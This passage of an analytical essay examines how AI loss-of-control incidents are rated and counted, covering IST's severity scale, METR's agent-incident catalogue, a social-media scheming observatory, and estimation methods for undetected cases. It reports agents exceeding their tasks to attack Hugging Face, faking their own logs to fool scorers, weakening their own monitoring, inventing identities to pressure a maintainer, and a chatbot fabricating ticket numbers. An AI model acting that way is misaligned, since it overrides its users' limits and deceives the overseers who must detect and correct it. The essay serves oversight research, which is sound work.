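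The agents were at least partly aware of the limits. METR found that those attacking Hugging Face recognised that doing so was outside their assigned task. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "not okay", but then decided that the environment must be staged and went ahead. It was wrong, and the open connection made the mistake harmful, but a more cautious system would have stopped once it recognised that publishing could be a real attack.

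The milder reading is most convincing as a claim about how severe the incidents were, because nobody has shown that any of these developers was unable to switch its agents off. Someone who reserves "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control, as Bengio and colleagues do, should exclude every incident in the table. The EU Code's wording is broader and would include OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI couldn't "reliably direct" them when they kept getting round its restrictions.

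### Rating the incidents from 0 to 5

In February, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) set out IST's scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. It was designed for events between a harmless glitch and a catastrophe. They call it a five-level scale, although it runs from 0 to 5. This is a shortened version of the scale.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has observed any sign of loss of control |
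| 1 | Signs appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more worrying behaviours in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more worrying behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

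The worrying behaviours come from a list of seven, which includes deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission.

On 6 August, IST rated the summer's incidents at Level 2. It considered the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's evaluations and a set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took 17 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer noticed. IST chose Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from tests into real systems and all the incidents involved acquiring resources without authorisation.

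The rating looks low by the scale's own criteria. IST found two of the seven behaviours in the Hugging Face attack, which seems to be enough for Level 3. It found three in the UK case, and three in a single case is one of the signs of Level 4. IST could answer that a case must show all the main signs of Level 4 together, and that these incidents weren't widespread. The scale's wording allows this reading, but that still doesn't explain why the Hugging Face attack falls short of Level 3.

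IST also published its rating almost three weeks before METR reported that agents had worked on falsifying their own records. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked. METR saw only small trials of the technique but can't rule out that it missed subtler fakes. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means only that the logs still showed the agents setting up the fakes.

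Whether this was strategic concealment depends on whom the agents meant to deceive. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, and they discussed it openly in reasoning that people could read. That scorer didn't exist, because OpenAI wasn't checking how the agents had got their answers. But they planned the deception and shared the tools for it, and a false record can mislead a human investigator even if the agent wrote it for a machine. I would count it as concealment, although it did little to hide the attack from OpenAI.

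Counting it doesn't automatically put the incident at Level 4. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether the situation can, in theory, still be reversed. She mentions active concealment as something people might see at Level 4. The two tests give different results for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents tried to hide things but OpenAI could still stop them.

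Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control by what an operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert", but their levels depend on documented evidence, so concealment can raise a rating only after someone discovers it. By 10 July, the agents had been back on the internet for two days, but an analyst who knew only what OpenAI's incident responders knew that day would have seen a compromised repository inside a research environment and chosen Level 1.

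## What each definition does to incident counts

Someone counting incidents on 10 July would also have missed the agents' return to the internet, but would have included it if they had counted in August. A monthly total therefore depends on when someone compiles it, and even more on what they count as an incident.

In its summary, *Signals in the Noise* credits an observatory in London with documenting hundreds of real-world incidents, but also says that the paper's own detection methods are untested on real incidents "because none have been confirmed". Both statements can be true, because the observatory collects cases in which AI systems disobeyed or misled their users, while the second statement is presumably about systems operating outside human control. A journalist counting losses of control so far could take either zero or several hundred from the same summary.

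### One loss in three registers

Suppose a company loses the ability to stop its agent on 1 March. Its engineers find out on 1 July, when they try to shut the agent down and it keeps running. They repair the fault on 8 July. An observation-based register shows one event in July. A capacity-based register shows a loss that had already lasted 122 days when the engineers discovered it. Whoever keeps that register has to revise the published totals for March to June to include the loss.

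| | Capacity-based | Observation-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A period when correction would fail | A failure that somebody saw | A period when operators couldn't see that correction was needed |
| This company's entry | 1 March to 8 July (129 days) | 1 July, repaired after 7 days | 1 March to 1 July (122 days) |
| April's total, published in May | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| April's total, after revision | 1 | 0 | 1 |
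| Natural thing to divide by | Days on which agents were running | Attempts at correction | Occasions when an agent needed correcting |

The last row can change a rate greatly. Suppose 100 companies each run one agent for a year, and five of them lose the ability to stop their agent for 122 days each. Companies are then without control for 610 of 36,500 agent-days, or 1.7% of the time. If the companies attempt 20 shutdowns in total that year and five fail, the observation-based rate is 25%. If the agents need correcting on 50 occasions and the companies fail to notice in time on 30 of them, the knowledge-based rate is 60%.

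Revising old totals also makes the most recent months look best. Suppose 16 losses begin at the start of every month, and operators discover half of the remaining hidden ones each month. At the end of December, a register sorted by start date contains 15 losses for September, 14 for October, 12 for November and 8 for December. The count falls by almost half from September to December, although the same number of losses began each month. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they count infections by the date of the first symptoms, and they correct for it using past reporting delays. The same correction would work for a register of AI incidents, but only for losses that somebody eventually discovers.

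Sorting by discovery date avoids this illusion but creates another, because the total jumps whenever people search harder. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and plans for a framework for disclosing such cases (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Later that month, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. If even one in a hundred of those turns out to be an incident, a register sorted by discovery date will show a sharp rise in autumn, though many of the incidents may have happened in spring or summer.

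### One flaw in 10,000 deployments

Suppose a developer sends 10,000 companies a faulty update that makes each company's agent restart after any shutdown. That month, three of the companies try to stop their agent and see it restart. Depending on the unit of counting, this is one flaw, 10,000 losses of control or three observed failures.

The 10,000 failures should count as one incident when measuring how often developers release faulty updates, because they have a single cause and are hardly better evidence on that question than one failure would be. They should count as 10,000 when measuring how many businesses are exposed. It is a mistake to add the two kinds of count together. If 40 unrelated faults occur in the same month, the total is 10,040, and nobody looking at the chart would notice if the 40 fell to 20 the following year.

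Existing databases count incidents in different units. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event into one entry. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry for nearly 700 cases that the London observatory had collected, and *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is another for over 300 more. Together, about a thousand cases added two to the monitor's total, which was roughly 17,600 incidents and hazards in September.

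The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit cases to, numbers incidents separately from the reports about them, so a widely covered event doesn't look like several events. One recent entry, incident 1697, which includes report 7977, concerns a Californian police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The system apparently did what its user wanted, so the database's total shouldn't be read as a count of lost control.

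A register can avoid choosing between one incident and many by recording the cause once and listing the number of deployments it affected. It could record the attack on Hugging Face the same way, as one attack by about 700 agents.

### Counting what people post

The observatory belongs to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute funds it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tested the observatory's method in *Scheming in the wild* by searching X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 about AI systems behaving badly. A post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and include either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The researchers wanted transcripts of what a system had done, not just complaints.

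The search produced 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored it out of 9 for evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developer or user doesn't share) or related behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. After the researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, 698 incidents remained.

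A score of 5 means the evidence is clear and scheming or something related explains it better than an ordinary error does, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in doubt. The threshold strongly affects the total.

| Minimum score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter rule would have removed most of them. The scoring seems reasonable. On 52 test posts, agreement between two human experts was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Claude's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77. But at that level of agreement, many posts could still have scored one point higher or lower.

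Merging posts into incidents also involves judgement. Shaffer Shane and colleagues grouped posts that described an event in similar language. They then merged groups that concerned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the wording was similar enough, and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They acknowledge that the method may miss some duplicates and merge some separate events. If a flawed coding agent deleted two strangers' files in the same month, the study might count one incident or two.

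The figure of 698 isn't a count of lost control under any of the three definitions. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite several commands to stop, which is an observed failure of correction. In another, a coding assistant secretly removed adult content from a user's configuration file and admitted this when the user confronted it. The user hadn't known anything needed correcting, but nothing suggests he couldn't have corrected it. In a third, an agent invented the results of financial tests it had never run. Somebody would have to reread the cases with one definition in mind to get a total for that definition.

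The data also cannot include a loss of control that is still unnoticed. According to Eastern Eye (2026), software developers posted most of this year's cases, and an incident can enter the database only after somebody notices it, recognises that it matters and reports it publicly. The invoice company's managers would therefore have posted nothing between March and November. If users notice half of all incidents, recognise half of those as important and post about a tenth of the ones they recognise, only about 2.5% can be counted.

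Consistent with this explanation, the researchers saw no clear examples of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning differs from the process that produced its answer. They suggest that such cases may be too subtle for people to notice outside experiments. The posts can reveal a deception only after it has failed. Grok, xAI's chatbot, told one user for months about internal review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist, and admitted this only when confronted.

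### When the count rises

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The researchers therefore doubt that more discussion explains the whole rise, though they accept that people may have become more likely to share good evidence.

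The arithmetic of detection shows why this is hard to settle:

recorded incidents = true incidents × detection probability.

If there are 100 incidents a month and the detection probability is 0.2, the register receives 20 reports. If the probability rises to 0.4, it receives 40, even though the number of incidents is the same. A month with 200 incidents and a detection probability of 0.2 would also produce 40 reports, so a regulator comparing reports could not tell that it had twice as many incidents as the month with 100 incidents and a probability of 0.4.

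In the study's data, the number of true incidents depends on how much people use agents and how often an agent misbehaves per use. The 4.9-fold increase is therefore the product of growth in use, in misbehavior per use, and in detection. If detection grew 1.7-fold, as discussion did, then true incidents grew about 2.9-fold. If people also used agents about three times as much by March, each use was no riskier than before. If neither detection nor use grew, agents became almost five times as likely to misbehave per use. The posts alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

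The centre's more recent figures are ambiguous in the same way. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, and its total had reached 1,664 by 9 August, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* compares the 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. June's average was 5.3 a day. Agents may have behaved better in June, but users may also have become less interested in reporting them after the first wave of publicity. Their interest could have revived in the second half of July, when the attack on Hugging Face was in the news.

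Detection could also be getting worse. *Signals in the Noise* finds that people review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, so incidents involving the most widely trusted agents may be the least likely to be detected. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. If she is right, even a steeply rising count could understate the rise in actual incidents.

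Changing the denominator can reverse a trend. The OECD notes that media coverage of incidents has grown recently but has fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI company profits, even with no change in how agents behave.

### What caught cases can show

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases more selectively. In June 2026, it contained 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

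None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if companies had used it. That conclusion may no longer hold for more recent agents. In October, OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring of their own work in two cases, according to Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI-Agent schaltet eigene Überwachung ab*.

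The finding is also partly a result of the method, because cases that no monitoring could catch would be unlikely to appear in a catalogue, however common they were. METR warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or didn't report.

The count of 44 cases depends heavily on who looked for incidents and who published them. METR took 18 from its own tests of models' abilities, after a quick review for the most interesting examples. It had found over 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and including them all would have more than doubled the catalogue. Another 24 cases came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two anonymously. Two or more companies may have had similar incidents without publishing enough detail to use, so ranking developers by their number of cases would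 mostly rank them by how much they disclose.

The five cases prove that agents can deceive people well, which matters to anyone who designs monitoring. They also show roughly what such deception looks like. But 5 out of 44 isn't an estimate of how often it happens, because METR didn't sample at random from everything that agents did.

We can infer a little about uncaught cases from caught ones if agents sometimes fail to hide what they did. METR's wording excludes only *effective* steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so some of the 44 agents may have tried and failed. If agents fail at one in five such attempts, each failed attempt in the catalogue would suggest about four successful ones that left nothing to find. If a thorough search found no failed attempts, that would be somewhat reassuring, because the chance of 20 attempts all succeeding would be only about 1%. That reassurance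 disappears as agents improve, because they leave fewer failed attempts to find even when they make many attempts.

A test with a known number of runs avoids part of this problem. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%), according to the horizon-scanning service Shaping Tomorrow. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%. If the institute had found no such runs, it could still have claimed that the true rate was probably below 2.5%, which a catalogue with no entries wouldn't support.

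The same tests give a count of ten if the unit is runs and 19 if it is actions. Hindustan Times attributes 17 of the actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, so IST's figure of 17, quoted earlier, evidently covers only Mythos 5. The split alone doesn't show which model is safer, because that also depends on how many runs each model made and how many separate runs the 17 actions came from.

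The choice of runs matters even more. Anthropic's review found six runs in 141,006, or one in 23,501, in which Claude had reached other people's systems. The institute's rate is about 1,900 times as high. The two rates can't be used to compare Claude's behavior directly, because the tasks were different and Anthropic's total presumably includes many runs in which an agent had no route to the internet. A useful denominator would include only the runs in which the agent could have done what is being counted.

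Even when the total number of runs is known, the rate includes only *recorded* unsanctioned actions. If the institute's reviewers missed half of the affected runs, the true figure was 20 in 122. But they could reread all 122 runs to check, whereas nobody can reread every conversation that users didn't post.

### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists often have to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all, and their method also works for incidents. Two teams search for incidents separately. The first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 12 cases are on both lists. The second team has therefore found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding the cases that the first team missed, its own 30 cases are about 30% of the total:

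estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams have found 58 different cases (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unfound. The estimate is rough even if every assumption holds, because the overlap is only 12 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 65 to 130.

Concealment makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 50 cases beyond those 100 in which the agent hid its actions so well that neither team finds them. The lists still contain 40 and 30 cases with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 150. Partial concealment also lowers the estimate. A false log entry that fools the first team will probably fool the second, so both teams find mostly the same easy cases. Their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and a larger overlap gives a smaller estimate.

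Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the teams describe cases so differently that they recognise only eight of the 12 shared ones, the estimate rises to 150. Teams that search in different places will also have too little overlap, which inflates the estimate. METR's catalogue and the observatory's posts would be a poor pair because METR draws on its own tests and on what developers have published or shared with it, while the observatory relies on posts on X. A near-zero overlap between them would reflect these different sources and wouldn't be evidence of millions of incidents.

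The method works best when two teams use different techniques on the same material. For example, one team could read agents' reasoning from 10,000 runs while the other checks network records from the same runs. The second team might then catch an agent whose misleading reasoning fooled the first. The estimate therefore depends less on a single kind of concealment, though it would still leave out an agent that managed both kinds.

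Testers can also measure the detection probability directly by staging incidents. If they plant 50 in a company's logs and its monitors flag 15, the detection probability is about 0.3. If the monitors flagged 30 real incidents over the same period, there were probably about 100. This estimate holds only if the staged incidents are as hard to spot as the real ones, and testers know only about the real ones that somebody caught. The result therefore applies to agents that hide their actions about as well as the testers hid the staged incidents.

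### A register that keeps the dates apart

A register that stores only a date and a description limits readers to one definition. If it separately records the start, the discovery, the detection method and the confidence in each claim, readers can apply any definition they prefer. The invoice company's entry might look like this, with an invented day in November.

| Field | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
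| Cause | Second process under a maintenance account | High |
| Deployments affected | 1 | Medium: nobody has checked other customers |
| Start | Between 1 and 31 March | High: a server backup shows the process |
| Discovery | 12 November | High |
| Detection method | A shutdown failed in ordinary use | High |
| Correction completed | 12 November | Medium: engineers will check again in a week |
| Shutdown attempts and drills this year | 1 attempt, 0 drills | High |

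An analyst using the capacity-based definition would measure from the start to the completed correction. One using the knowledge-based definition would measure from the start to the discovery, and one using the observation-based definition would record a single event on 12 November. None of them would need more information from the company.

An incident register should record separate times for the alarm, the start of human review and the point at which the agent stopped. Berliner Zeitung reports that when an OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and an employee began to review it three minutes later. But the agent kept running for about two and a half hours after gaining access. A register with a single field for detection lag would show 15 minutes, which would make the response look excellent and leave out its slowest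 part, stopping the agent.

Recording the detection method helps to explain changes in the total, because a rise could come from better detection or from worse agents or controls. If a register grows from 20 entries a month to 40, and all 20 extra entries come from a monitor that companies installed that month, better detection is the likely cause. If failures per 1,000 routine drills also double, and the drills haven't changed, the agents or their controls have probably become worse.

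If somebody spent 20 hours investigating each of the 306 cases that the observatory recorded in July, the work would occupy about 40 people full time. Most of those cases were minor, and small companies might stop reporting if every report led to a long form. It would take less work to collect a few basic fields in every case and fully investigate only the serious cases and a random sample of the rest. Analysts could estimate the typical delay before discovery from a random sample of 30 a month.

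False precision is harder to deal with. If a form requires a start date, someone who knows only that the fault began in spring may write "1 March", and an analyst may later report an average delay of 122.4 days. The form should accept a range of dates or "unknown", and anyone who publishes an average should state how much it depends on guesses. The confidence grades have a similar weakness, because the operator assigns them and may prefer a late start date that makes its detection look quick. The nuclear regulators' rule for late tests would limit this, because it dates a failure from when the test was due unless firm evidence shows otherwise. The registrar could also check the grades by counting how many entries marked "high" needed correction when new evidence appeared.

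Detailed entries for the losses that operators found may also make a register look more complete than it is. One remedy is to require every operator, including those with nothing to report, to state how many drills it ran and how many of its agents' sessions somebody reviewed. The number of drills matters because a company that reports no failures can't put an upper limit on its failure rate without them. If it had no failures in 52 varied drills, it can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 6% for attempts like those drills.
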